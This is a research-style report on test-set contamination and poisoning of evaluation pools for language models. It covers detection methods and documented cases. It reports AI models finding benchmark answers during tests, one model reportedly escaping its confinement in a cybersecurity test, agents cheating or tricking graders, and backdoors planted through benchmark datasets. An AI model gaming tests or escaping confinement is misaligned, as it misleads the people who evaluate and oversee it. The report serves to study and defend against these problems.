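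Training on a single copy of the test set barely changed the scores, but it did reduce the loss. Schaeffer and colleagues used their clean models to estimate the lowest loss an uncontaminated model could reach with unlimited computing power. Almost every model trained on at least one copy had a loss below that limit. The exact limit is unreliable because the estimate extrapolates from a few small models to infinite computing power. Still, the result suggests that contamination can affect a model's predictions at levels too low to noticeably change its score.

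Later training can hide or weaken the effect of contamination. Training on more fresh text diluted the copies of the test set. Further training on MATH's separate training problems reduced test loss for models trained on fewer than ten copies, but increased it for models trained on more. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the models trained on more copies forgot some of the solutions they had memorised.

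### Near-equivalents of test items

Developers try to filter out exact copies of test items, but equivalent problems in different words are harder to catch. Spiesberger and colleagues call training on these equivalent problems "soft contamination". They define a training example as a "semantic duplicate" of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough for a model to solve the test item. In the taxonomy above, a reworded test question is direct contamination, while an independently written problem with the same logic is closer to distributional contamination.

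Researchers looked for near-equivalents of test items in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish that data. They searched a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all the data from later training. Software found the passages closest in meaning to each test item, and a language model judged a selection of them. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one near-equivalent, as did 76% of the CodeForces competition problems. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the matching pairs.

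The MBPP result is less alarming than it sounds because the exercises include common programming tasks. One asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which programmers write all the time. A large collection of code would almost certainly contain an equivalent, just as a month of chatbot traffic contains requests for cover letters.

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues gave Olmo 3 extra training on one half of a test and then tested it on both halves. They also gave it a related test to see whether it had learned anything broader. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Where they tried several kinds of near-equivalent, it shows the result for the kind that produced the highest score on the practised half.

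| Test | Before | Exact copies: practised / other half | Near-equivalents: practised / other half | Related test, before and after near-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 87.5 / 87.9 | 28.3 → 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| MBPP (Python exercises) | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

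Training Olmo 3 on one half of MuSR raised its score on the other half just as much, but did not improve its score on a separate set of detective puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning that the model gets better at the test without getting better at the wider skill. The detective puzzles are a weak check, though, because Olmo 3 scored only slightly above guessing on them.

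The other two tests don't show the same pattern. Near-equivalents hardly helped on ZebraLogic, and one kind lowered the score to about 28%. This result is hard to interpret because Olmo 3's original training data already contained about half of ZebraLogic. Training on near-equivalents of MBPP problems also raised the score on HumanEval, a different coding test, by almost 12 points, which looks more like real learning. The practice examples included worked reasoning from Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, so some of the gains may come from imitating that model.

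Spiesberger and colleagues then tested a more realistic level of contamination. They estimated from the MBPP search that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples were near-equivalents of any given item. They trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 examples, including four near-equivalents of each of 125 MuSR problems. After ten passes through the data, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than versions trained on clean data on the other 125 problems, for which no near-equivalents had been added.

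This is strong evidence that a few near-equivalents per item can matter, but "realistic" needs qualification. The dose came from simple coding exercises, and the search had found no near-equivalents of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. The duplicates of all 125 problems together made up 5% of the training examples. Olmo 3 showed no gain on the other half after five passes, and part of the later gap appeared because the clean version got worse.

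### From small models to large ones

Schaeffer and colleagues caution that results from models with at most 344 million parameters may not apply to larger ones. Leading commercial models are far larger, and the evidence on how model size changes the effect of contamination is mixed.

Larger models can benefit more from the same exposure. In the MATH experiment, a given number of copies reduced the loss proportionally more in larger models. Angulo and colleagues cite a machine-translation experiment by Kocyigit and colleagues in which contamination inflated scores about 2.5 times as much for a model with 8 billion parameters as for one with 1 billion. Contamination could therefore change which model ranks first, even if all the models saw the same test.

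More capable models may also make better use of reworded items. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on paraphrased or translated test questions, and it matched GPT-4, then a leading model, on the originals. Schaeffer and colleagues trained much smaller models on the original wording and found no benefit on reworded questions. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of size, but together they suggest that the small-model result underestimates how much training on one wording of a question can raise scores on another.

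However, larger models usually train on much more text, which dilutes any test items in it. When Schaeffer and colleagues added fresh text, the larger of the models they compared lost the benefit of contamination more readily. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that removing overlaps with two popular tests, MMLU and HellaSwag, from the training data did not lower a 7-billion-parameter model's scores. The researchers removed only passages that contained both a question's text and at least one of its answer options, so reworded versions could have remained.

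Ordinary training data also seems to contain much less test material than the 100 copies that raised MATH scores sharply. *K2-Horizon* reports test matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of its training data. That is far below the 2% of training tokens for Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model, although shares of documents and tokens aren't directly comparable, and the 0.026% leaves out paraphrases.

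All these experiments used tests with right answers. None measured how training on old conversations affects how often a model produces harassment or invented facts when a developer replays those conversations. The closest evidence is Williams and colleagues' comparison of GPT-5.4 on older and newer conversations, which can't separate the effect of training from changes in what people asked.

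## How contamination is detected, and the documented cases

In the previous section's experiments, researchers could measure contamination because they had put the test items into the training data themselves. Outsiders can rarely see a finished model's training data, so they have to infer from the model's behaviour whether it was trained on a test. The developer can see the data, but nobody can read trillions of words, so a team can train on a test set without noticing.

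### Five ways to look for it

| Method | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Matching runs of words | The training data | Paraphrases and translations |
| Likelihood tests | The probability the model gives to each token | Whether a text is familiar or merely easy to predict |
| Rewritten or newer items | Access to the model, and new items of equal difficulty | Leaked knowledge that also helps with the new items |
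| In-context tests (CoDeC) | Token probabilities and several items from the test | Which individual items leaked |
| Free continuation | A model that keeps writing after it has answered | Items the model learned from but can't recite |

Software can match runs of words by searching the training data for every sequence of, say, 13 consecutive words in a test item. Shorter sequences produce false alarms from stock phrases, while longer ones can miss an item after a small edit. Developers who test on logged conversations can use a simpler method if they keep each conversation's identifier, which is to compare the identifiers in the training and test sets. This catches a conversation that appears in both sets, but not an exam question that two users pasted into separate chats.

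Likelihood tests use the model's loss, described in the previous section. For a text $x$ of $T$ tokens, the average loss is

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A model's loss on a text is low when the text is easy for it to predict, and it tends to be lower for an item from the training data than for a similar item the model wasn't trained on. Comparing losses is a sensitive method. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment with MATH, a single copy of the test lowered the loss while scores barely moved. But as Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a low loss doesn't necessarily mean memorisation. A formulaic cover letter is easy to predict even if the model wasn't trained on it. The method therefore needs comparison texts that are equally predictable and certainly new. For chat logs, later messages are the obvious comparison,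 provided that people's requests haven't changed.

One variant uses the order of the items instead of comparison texts. A model that was not trained on a test file should not consistently assign a higher probability to the published order than to a random one. If it does, the file was probably in its training data. This check fails if the developer shuffled the items before training, or if the training data contained them only one at a time, on different web pages.

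Researchers can also write new items that require the same ability and see whether the score falls. *Reasoning or Memorization?* used this method to examine why several studies had found that Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, got better at mathematics even when its training rewarded random or wrong answers. The gains appeared mostly on public tests such as MATH-500 and AIME, and seldom in other models such as Llama. The researchers generated new, long arithmetic problems, and on these only correct rewards produced steady improvement. The earlier gains may therefore have come from solutions in Qwen2.5's earlier training data. But long arithmetic is a narrower skill than competition mathematics, so the new problems aren't an exact substitute.

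CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, uses each item as its own comparison. The tester measures how probable the model finds a test item on its own, then again after showing it a few other items from the same test. If the test is new to the model, the extra items usually help, because they reveal the format and the topic. If the model has memorised the test, they add little and can disrupt the recall. For item $x_i$ and extra items $c_i$, the change is

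$$\Delta_i = \log p(x_i \mid c_i) - \log p(x_i)$$

The contamination score is the share of items with a negative $\Delta_i$. A high score applies to the test as a whole, and training on very similar material could also produce one.

Free continuation produces the evidence that is easiest to understand. The tester asks a question and lets the model keep writing after it answers. If the model goes on to write out other questions from the same test, with their answers, it has almost certainly seen them. Older versions of this method gave the model the first half of a question and asked for the rest, but Qin and colleagues note that a correct completion could then have other explanations, because the model was given half the question.

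### Inspection of open data: Soofi S

Soofi S is an open model for German and English with about 30 billion parameters. A consortium of German research institutes and companies released it in July 2026 and published much of its training data. Soon after, people outside the project found that one of the datasets contained reworded questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), the project's own technical report, attributes the contamination to a label. The consortium had built the dataset, QA-base, from paraphrased practice questions for 25 standard tests. Most such tests have separate parts for training and testing. GPQA has only test questions, but they carry the default label "train" on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. The script that selected the material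 relied on that label, so the consortium trained Soofi S on paraphrased GPQA questions in English and in machine-translated German.

A wider audit found the same mistake with three more tests: TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks. The consortium had not reported results on any of them but disclosed the problem so that nobody else would take Soofi S's scores on them at face value.

The team had tracked test scores throughout training and saw nothing odd. On GPQA Diamond, the most widely used part of GPQA, the score climbed gradually from 32.3 to 43.4 in the phase that included the leaked questions. In the same phase, scores rose by 18.3 points on HumanEval and by 9 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU. The leaked questions were reworded and made up a tiny part of the data, and Droste and colleagues conclude that the resulting rise looked just like real learning. A verbatim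 copy of the test, repeated many times, might have caused a sudden jump.

The consortium removed GPQA Diamond and its German version from all its results. It also recalculated the averages without GPQA for all 16 models in the comparison, and withdrew a group of tests that had included it. It says the rankings didn't change. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* reports that before the withdrawal, Soofi S had scored 9.6 points higher on GPQA Diamond than Nemotron 3 Nano, an Nvidia model with the same architecture. Nobody knows how much of that lead came from the leak, and finding out would require retraining the model without the leaked questions.

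The consortium will check each dataset against a list based on how its makers originally described it, which deals with the cause. It will also search its training data for runs of words that match its tests, but this search would probably have missed many of these questions because they had been paraphrased or translated.

Consortium members responded that the episode shows the value of openness, since outsiders could find the problem only because the data were public. The Decoder also reports that Ellamind, a partner that helped build Soofi S, tested the model on its own unpublished questions and confirmed the results. This isn't an independent check, but the consortium has made about 152,000 individual results available for anyone to verify.

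Removing GPQA leaves some doubt about the other scores, because QA-base deliberately included practice questions modelled on standard tests. Soofi S beats Olmo 3 by 10.8 points on HumanEval, but scores 31.0 to Olmo 3's 32.1 on LBPP, a coding test designed with contamination in mind. Practice on the style of familiar tests could produce this pattern, although one test is weak evidence.

The GPQA leak itself was clearly an error. The consortium has explained how it happened, and a team trying to hide test questions would be unlikely to publish the dataset that contained them.

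### Continuation: ERNIE-5.5 and MiMo-V2.5

In November 2026, Qin and colleagues applied free continuation to four Chinese base models, which have been pretrained but not trained to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and a question from one of 20 public tests, switched off the signals that normally end a reply, and collected the text it produced after its answer.

ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from Baidu, often wrote out the rest of the test. After solving one HumanEval problem, it produced the next four in order, with the official solutions. It also reproduced the original's typo "examble". In one output on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, 14 of the next 15 questions matched the test completely.

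Qin and colleagues counted a test item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, all the answer options or accompanying text, and the official answer, in one piece. The rule ignores differences in capitalization and spacing, but it excludes paraphrases and different programs that solve the same problem. Under this rule, ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base 73.8%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base 9.1%, and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base 6.7%. HumanEval has been public since 2021, so any large collection of web text probably contains copies. Ordinary web data could explain the lower figures, but the gap suggests that ERNIE and MiMo had much heavier exposure.

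The rule can still produce false alarms. For each of the four models, it flagged between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande as leaked. WinoGrande is made of paired sentences that differ by one word, so a model given one sentence can often produce the other without having trained on it. Qin and colleagues therefore don't treat these matches as evidence of leakage.

More often, the rule misses exposure. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's problems but can have different official solutions. MiMo reproduced 72.0% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 7.9% of the items counted once the solution also had to match. Qin and colleagues let the models write 4,096 tokens on GPQA but only 256 on MMLU, so a low figure for MMLU may partly reflect the shorter limit. A result of zero also doesn't prove that a model is uncontaminated. The method works poorly on finished chatbots, which have learned to stop after answering.

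#### What the Anti-Hack score measures

Qin and colleagues then recalculated each model's results with every leaked item marked wrong. They call this the Anti-Hack score. For $N$ items, where $s_i$ is the model's ordinary score on item $i$ and $\ell_i$ is 1 if the item leaked and 0 if not, it is

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i(1-\ell_i)$$

| Base model | Average over 20 tests | Anti-Hack average |
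|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. The Anti-Hack score is a good measure of how much of a model's score comes from items it can recite, but a poor estimate of what the model would score on a clean test, because it assumes the model would have failed every question it had seen. ERNIE could recite 158 of the 164 HumanEval problems, so its Anti-Hack score there could not have exceeded 3.66%, however good it was at programming.

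The published figures also allow a different calculation: ERNIE's score on only those items that it didn't recite.

| Test | Items recited | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Score on items not recited | Best original score among the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100 (only 6 problems) | 98.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6 | 14.2 | 97.3 | 95.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 91.2 | 17.2 | about 86 | 85.3 |
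| GPQA | 34.6% | 59.2 | 32.8 | 50.2 | 50.9 |

On GPQA, ERNIE got 76% of the recited questions right. It got 50% of the others right, about the same as its rivals. The leak therefore seems to have added roughly nine points to its GPQA score, unless the recited questions were easier. On OpenBookQA, it did almost as well on the questions it didn't recite as on those it did. Repeating the calculation for all 20 tests gives an average of about 84, which would keep ERNIE in first place.

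ERNIE may still have trained on the remaining items without being able to recite them. The two calculations rank the models so differently that neither establishes which is best. Testing the models on new questions of the same difficulty would give a better answer.

#### What the recitations say about intent

ERNIE's recitations follow the order of the test files, which suggests that its training data contained whole files or close copies of them, but they don't show how the files got there. The mistake made with Soofi S could explain the presence of GPQA, whose questions are labeled "train", but not GSM8K, which has separate training and test parts. A developer could also have collected copies of test files from code-sharing sites and not filtered them out. Deliberate training on tests would look much the same from outside, although ERNIE reproduced no complete items from some popular tests,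 including MATH-500 and HellaSwag. The evidence establishes that ERNIE and MiMo were exposed to test material, but not whether this was careless or intentional.

Baidu released ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base on 5 November as a shared starting point for fine-tuning and research, according to IT之家's *百度文心开源发布 ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base 高效基座模型，总参数 280B*, a Chinese news report. Baidu described filtering its web pages for quality and removing duplicates from its code, and compared the model with the same three rivals on 30 tests. Researchers who build on ERNIE will inherit any test items it has memorised. If they add a new training method and report a higher score on GSM8K, the gain may come from memorised items rather than the method, which is the problem *Reasoning or Memorization?* found with Qwen2.5.

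### Recall of hidden test rules: Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, a combined ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the older model is a useful comparison.

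The evidence of contamination comes from Terminal-Bench, a collection of tasks that a model solves by running commands on a computer. A set of tests then checks the result. The model has no access to these tests while it works, although Terminal-Bench's makers host the dataset and the testing software online. On 3 November, R40 Research published a report, not peer reviewed, on whether Kimi had learned the tests' contents. According to Qin and colleagues' summary of its main finding, in 23.3% of attempts K3.1 stated rules that exist only in the hidden tests, as if they were part of its instructions. K3 never did. When the R40 researchers edited a task file to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 kept applying the old rule.

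Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment in two settings, with one attempt per task. In the first, the model solved the task, and an automatic judge searched its reasoning for rules that appeared in neither the instructions nor anything the model had read while working. In the second, they wrote the start of the model's reasoning to get it to list the instructions it had received.

| Tasks where the model stated a hidden rule | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
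|---|---|---|
| While solving the task | 9 of 63 (14.3%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |
| When prompted to list its instructions | 34 of 66 (51.5%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |

A model that has to list instructions will tend to invent plausible ones, and some of these will match real tests, so K3.1's 51.5% would mean little without a comparison. K3's 9.1% roughly indicates how often such matches happen, and K3.1's rate is more than five times as high. Qin and colleagues used an automatic judge and call its findings "candidates", so some individual cases may be mistakes.

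Some hidden rules are also easier to guess than others. One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and the prompt doesn't specify how high or low each voice may go. K3.1 listed all four ranges that the hidden tests check, but harmony textbooks give standard ranges for the four voices, so a well-informed guess could come close.

Another example is harder to explain as a guess. In a task on measuring radioactivity in food, K3.1 considered whether the physics required an extra correction step. It rejected the step on the grounds that its instructions ruled it out, but the task contained no such instruction. Its answer without the correction passed the hidden test.

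Both models share the same earlier training, so K3.1 probably picked up the rules during its further training. Moonshot might have included text from the tests, or it might have trained the model by trial and error on the same tasks, in which case the model could have learned the rules from passing and failing, without any test text in its training data. Either would be direct contamination. Neither the R40 findings nor the replication shows whether anyone at Moonshot knew that the training material overlapped with Terminal-Bench.

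Qin and colleagues also tested K3.1 on MaxxBench, which makes small changes to 89 tasks from an existing coding test, such as requiring lowercase filenames. K3.1's success rate fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the changed ones. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the other model they tried, fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. These results are weaker evidence than the hidden rules, because the changed tasks may simply be harder and the comparison included no model known to be clean. With 89 tasks, the standard error of each score is around four or five points, so K3.1's slightly larger drop could easily be due to chance.

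Intent is easier to establish when a developer prepares a special model for a test, as Meta did with the version of Llama 4 it entered on Chatbot Arena. However, Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes, and that case involved no leaked answers.

### Audit: SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that people checked by hand for fairness. The problems come from SWE-bench, a test built from real software faults on GitHub. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped treating SWE-bench Verified as a useful measure of coding ability, for two reasons that affect scores in opposite directions.

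One was exposure to the problems during training. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of them, which tends to raise their scores. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the problems and their fixes are public.

The other was faulty tests. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. For example, a test might require a function name that doesn't appear in the problem. Such faults lower scores and are unrelated to contamination.

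The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose problems on which models did badly. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. A model that solves every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. To score higher, it must pass some of the faulty tests, either by luck or because it remembers details that the problem leaves out. Contamination can therefore determine whether a model passes these tests, even if it fully understands the problem.

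### Answers found during the test

Run-time acquisition leaves better evidence than contamination in training, because the model has to search for a page or open a file, and the developer can record every step. Someone still has to read the record, because the final score is no different when the model has found the answers this way.

Contamination can happen without any attempt to cheat. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) describes models that search the web to answer a question and find a page containing the same question, or a very similar one, with its answer. The model can then copy the answer instead of working it out. Makers and users of tests often publish them online for other researchers, so a model with a good search engine may find them easily.

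In other cases the model takes steps to get the answers. Anthropic investigated its own model's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and found runs in which the model had worked out which test it was taking and tracked down the answers. In August 2026, Chivers reported in Semafor that Kimi K3 had escaped its confinement during a cybersecurity test whose answers were freely available on the internet. The models' behaviour was deliberate in the sense that their steps served to find the answers, but these cases don't show that a developer wanted a false score.

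The problem may be common in some kinds of test. In July 2026, the AI security company Dreadnode published an audit that found cheating in 37.1% of the attempts scored as successful. Cheating can include tricking the grader as well as finding the answer, so this figure doesn't measure run-time acquisition alone. It also can't be applied to other tests, where the answers may be harder to reach.

When a test set is drawn from ordinary chats, it is often legitimate for the model to look something up. If the product includes web search, the developer wants to know how well the model answers with it. Replayed coding tasks are more vulnerable because the original user's problem may have been solved since, and a model with access to the current code could find the fix instead of writing one. OpenAI's coding simulation avoids the most obvious source by using the old code, but the network services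 its simulator can read may have changed since the conversation and could still contain the answer.

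## Poisoning the traffic from which a test set is drawn

Unlike contamination, which affects the model, poisoning the traffic changes the test. Suppose a group of users sends a chatbot thousands of requests designed to provoke insults, hoping to make the next model look abusive. If the developer samples some of these requests for its test, the new model's measured harassment rate goes up, even though the model treats other users no differently than it otherwise would have.

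Most research on data poisoning concerns attacks on training data, which change the model itself. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies tests and datasets that corrupt the models trained on them. It excludes cases where the developer uses the attacker's data only for evaluation, including poisoned pools, because none of that data reaches the model. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) examines roughly the reverse of a poisoned pool, in which a corrupted model keeps a high score so that more people will download it.

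A developer that finds planted conversations in a test pool can delete them and rerun the test, whereas a model that has learned from planted data may need retraining. But the developer has to find the conversations before it acts on the test score. A planted conversation can do both kinds of damage if the developer uses it for both testing and training.

### Three reasons to poison a pool

Someone who wants a release to go ahead, such as a customer waiting for the new model, could try to hide a real failure by sending large amounts of harmless traffic. The requests on which the model fails would then make up a smaller share of the pool.

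A competitor, or users attached to the old model, might want to block the release instead. They would send requests that the new model is likely to handle badly, which would make a rare failure look common.

Others may care about influencing what the developer works on rather than about the release. Developers try to fix the weaknesses they find in testing. A group that floods a chatbot with one kind of request could lead the developer to put more effort into handling such requests, or to make the model more cautious about a subject.

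### How far a share of the pool can move a score

In the mixture $(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q$ introduced earlier, $P$ is ordinary traffic, $Q$ is the attacker's traffic and $\varepsilon$ is the attacker's share of the pool. If the model's average score is $\mu_P$ on ordinary traffic and $\mu_Q$ on the attacker's, its average over the whole pool is

$$\mu = (1-\varepsilon)\mu_P + \varepsilon\mu_Q$$

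Subtracting $\mu_P$ from both sides gives the change that the attacker causes:

$$\mu - \mu_P = \varepsilon(\mu_Q - \mu_P)$$

When every item scores between 0 and 1, the two averages can't differ by more than 1, so the score can't move by more than $\varepsilon$. An attacker with 1% of the pool can change the average by at most one percentage point. This limit doesn't apply to measures with no upper bound, such as the length of a reply. The limit is for the whole pool, and a random sample may contain a larger or smaller share of the attacker's traffic.

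One percentage point would rarely matter on a coding test, where sampling error alone is often larger, but it matters a great deal when the developer is measuring rare misbehaviour. If an attacker sent 1,000 of the 100 million turns in a pool, and each always provoked a failure, the attacker's share would be only 0.001%, but it would add 1 failure per 100,000 turns. Williams and colleagues measured extremist content from GPT-5.2 at 0.8 per 100,000 turns, a rate that an attack of this size would more than double.

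Hiding a failure takes far more traffic than exaggerating one. The next table combines GPT-5.2's real failure rates with a hypothetical pool of 100 million ordinary turns. It assumes that the model fails on every turn meant to raise a rate and on none meant to lower it.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's rate per 100,000 turns | Turns needed to double it | Turns needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.8 | 800 | 100 million |
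| Harassment | 56.0 | about 56,000 | 100 million |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | about 269,000 | 100 million |

An attacker has to double the size of the pool to halve any rate by dilution. One person could send 800 messages in a few days, but sending 100 million would require a huge number of automated accounts, and the developer would almost certainly notice.

Dilution is more practical when a release gate has a fixed threshold and the model narrowly fails it. If the true rate is 2% above the limit, added harmless traffic needs to make up only about 2% of the pool to bring the measured rate down to the limit. In the hypothetical pool, that is still about two million turns.

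Hiding a failure takes far fewer conversations if they are removed from the pool than if harmless ones are added. At a rate of 0.8 per 100,000, the hypothetical pool contains 800 failures. If the people behind 400 of them stopped sharing their data, the measured rate would halve. This isn't poisoning under the definition used here, because nobody adds or alters material, but the test result is just as misleading.

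### Why a false alarm is harder than it looks

The 1,000-message example assumes that every message provokes a failure. An attacker can see how the current model responds, but the test score depends on a new model that outsiders usually can't use yet. If only one message in ten provoked a failure in the new model, the attacker would need about 10,000 messages for the same effect.

Random sampling also makes such a small attack unreliable. A sample of 200,000 turns, about the size of OpenAI's samples for its older models, would contain two of the attacker's turns on average if it were drawn from the invented pool, and about one sample in seven would contain none. At GPT-5.2's rate, the sample would also contain one or two genuine extremism failures. A developer that saw four failures instead of two would have little reason to delay a release.

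The ordinary rate also varies a lot. Across GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, extremist content went from 0.1 to 2.0, then to 0.8 and then to 4.6 per 100,000 turns. An increase of 1 per 100,000 from poisoning would be hard to distinguish from these changes, but for the same reason it would probably have little effect on decisions. Developers should have the least confidence in the rates that are easiest to distort.

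A developer can make the attack harder still by running the old and new models on the same items and measuring the difference in their failure rates. Requests that make both models fail leave this difference almost unchanged. To shift it, the attacker would have to find requests that only the new model handles badly, without having access to that model.

### Steering the developer through its failures

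Tests that consist entirely of past failures, such as OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, give an attacker much more influence. Suppose a developer collects failures from the invented pool, which contains 800 genuine cases of extremism and 1,000 planted ones. The planted turns are 0.001% of the pool but 56% of the failures. The limit derived above still holds, but $\varepsilon$ rises from 0.00001 to 0.56. People choosing items by hand might notice hundreds of similar requests, though probably not if the attacker varied them.

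Wu and colleagues provide the best experimental evidence that someone can influence a developer through a test. Their attacker publishes either a new test or a training dataset advertised as improving results on an existing test. Some of the material contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input has a particular feature. Developers who want higher scores have a reason to train on this material, and their models may acquire the backdoor as a result.

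The experiments covered three tasks, two small models (Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B) and five combinations of what the attacker controls and how the developer uses it. The attacker poisoned 2% to 10% of the original examples. In all 30 configurations, the model scored higher on the test and learned the backdoor, which worked on 82% to 100% of new inputs with the chosen feature. In one task, the models learned to classify text about AI as negative.

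Common precautions didn't prevent this. In one version, the developer used a language model to write new training examples based on the test items, then removed any that were too similar to the originals. The backdoor still worked at least 90% of the time.

One of the five combinations does involve a poisoned measurement. The attacker supplies both the training data and the test, and the developer follows good practice by not training on the test items. The model learns a backdoor and a shortcut from the training data. No test item contains the backdoor, but the attacker has designed the test to reward the shortcut. The shortcut therefore raises the score without improving the model's ability, and the higher score encourages the developer to keep the corrupted training data.

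An ordinary chatbot user has much less control than this attacker, who writes or edits an entire dataset. Nobody is likely to supply 2% of ChatGPT's traffic unnoticed. But 2% is easier to reach among the failures a developer collects for further work, as the extremism example shows. Steering may not even require training. Wu and colleagues cite research by Roesner and Kohno in which a poisoned test led to insecure code through changes to the prompts and software around an unchanged model.

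### Hobbyists, bots and real abuse

Traffic is poisoning only if someone sent it to change a test result, so a lot of strange or hostile traffic doesn't qualify. A developer that wants to forecast behaviour after release also has to ask whether the traffic will continue.

| Traffic | Poisoning? | Belongs in a forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists try to make the model misbehave for fun | No | Yes, since people will do the same to the new model |
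| A bot sends the same request all day for its owner's purposes | No | Only if it will keep running |
| A competitor's staff compare the chatbot with their own | No | Yes, if they will continue |
| A competitor's accounts try to make the next model look bad | Yes | No, if they will stop after the decision |
| Criminals use the chatbot to write scam messages | No | Yes, unless the developer shuts them out first |
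| Campaigners repeat a real failure to push up its measured rate | Yes | The failure does, but not at the inflated rate |

The scam case shows why a developer shouldn't simply delete everything that looks like abuse. If the criminals will still be active after the release, the new model will receive their requests too. Removing those requests from the test set would make the forecast too low, which is the same error an attacker would try to cause.

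The campaigners are harder to classify. Suppose they discover that the chatbot gives dangerous advice about a medicine, and they send the question that produces it 5,000 times so that the developer will take it seriously. They have poisoned the estimate of how often the problem occurs, but the problem is real. The developer should correct the estimate and fix the advice.

The developer also can't tell from the logs why someone sent a request. A hobbyist and a competitor may send the same one, and the developer sees only the account, the time and the words. Because ordinary users also try out the chatbot's abilities, an unusual or test-like request is weak evidence of an attack. Many accounts sending similar requests at the same time would be better evidence, although a popular social media post can cause this too.

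If a developer's staff try out a product and their conversations enter the pool from which the test set is drawn, they may change the result without meaning to. This is a sampling error, and it counts as poisoning only if they do it to influence the score.

### No documented attack on a release test

A search of research papers posted since June 2025 found no documented case of anyone sending traffic to a deployed model to influence a release test. The search did not cover news reports or the rest of the web, so it can't rule out a case reported there.

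Even a wider search might miss a real attack. Only the developer can inspect its private logs, and it may have good reasons not to publish what it finds. A small attack would also look much like an ordinary change in what people ask. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried. But without such cases, claims about how common or effective these attacks are have no direct support.

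Research shows that outsiders can write to the sources from which developers collect data. The main experiments all concern training, so they provide evidence about this access but much less about how poisoning would affect a test score.

### Writing to web data

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an attacker could get chosen material into datasets in actual use. Most earlier studies had assumed this was possible and looked only at the consequences.

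Carlini and colleagues first examined large image datasets that contain web addresses and captions instead of the images themselves. Anyone who wants the images has to download each one from its original site. Some of those sites' domain names had expired, so a stranger could buy one and supply different images to everyone who downloaded the dataset later. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M. They bought some expired domains, served no images from them, and counted the downloads they could have poisoned, which came to more than 800 across the datasets they studied.

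Carlini and colleagues' other attack targeted Wikipedia. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but many training datasets use snapshots of the site, which keep whatever is on each page when the software copies it. The researchers could predict that moment to within about half an hour for most articles. About a third of the edits that volunteers reversed had stayed up for more than an hour. The researchers estimated that well-timed edits could have put false text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The median was 8.2% among the other languages they studied.

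The researchers made these estimates from old edit records and, for ethical reasons, changed nothing on Wikipedia. They expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. They also looked for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack on two image datasets, by searching for domains that had changed owner and now served different images. The only match showed advertisements. In 2023, they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

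The expired-domain attack doesn't work on chat logs, because a developer keeps its own copy of each conversation, and buying a website later can't change that copy. The attack could affect a public test set that distributes links instead of files, or a replay in which the model opens live web pages.

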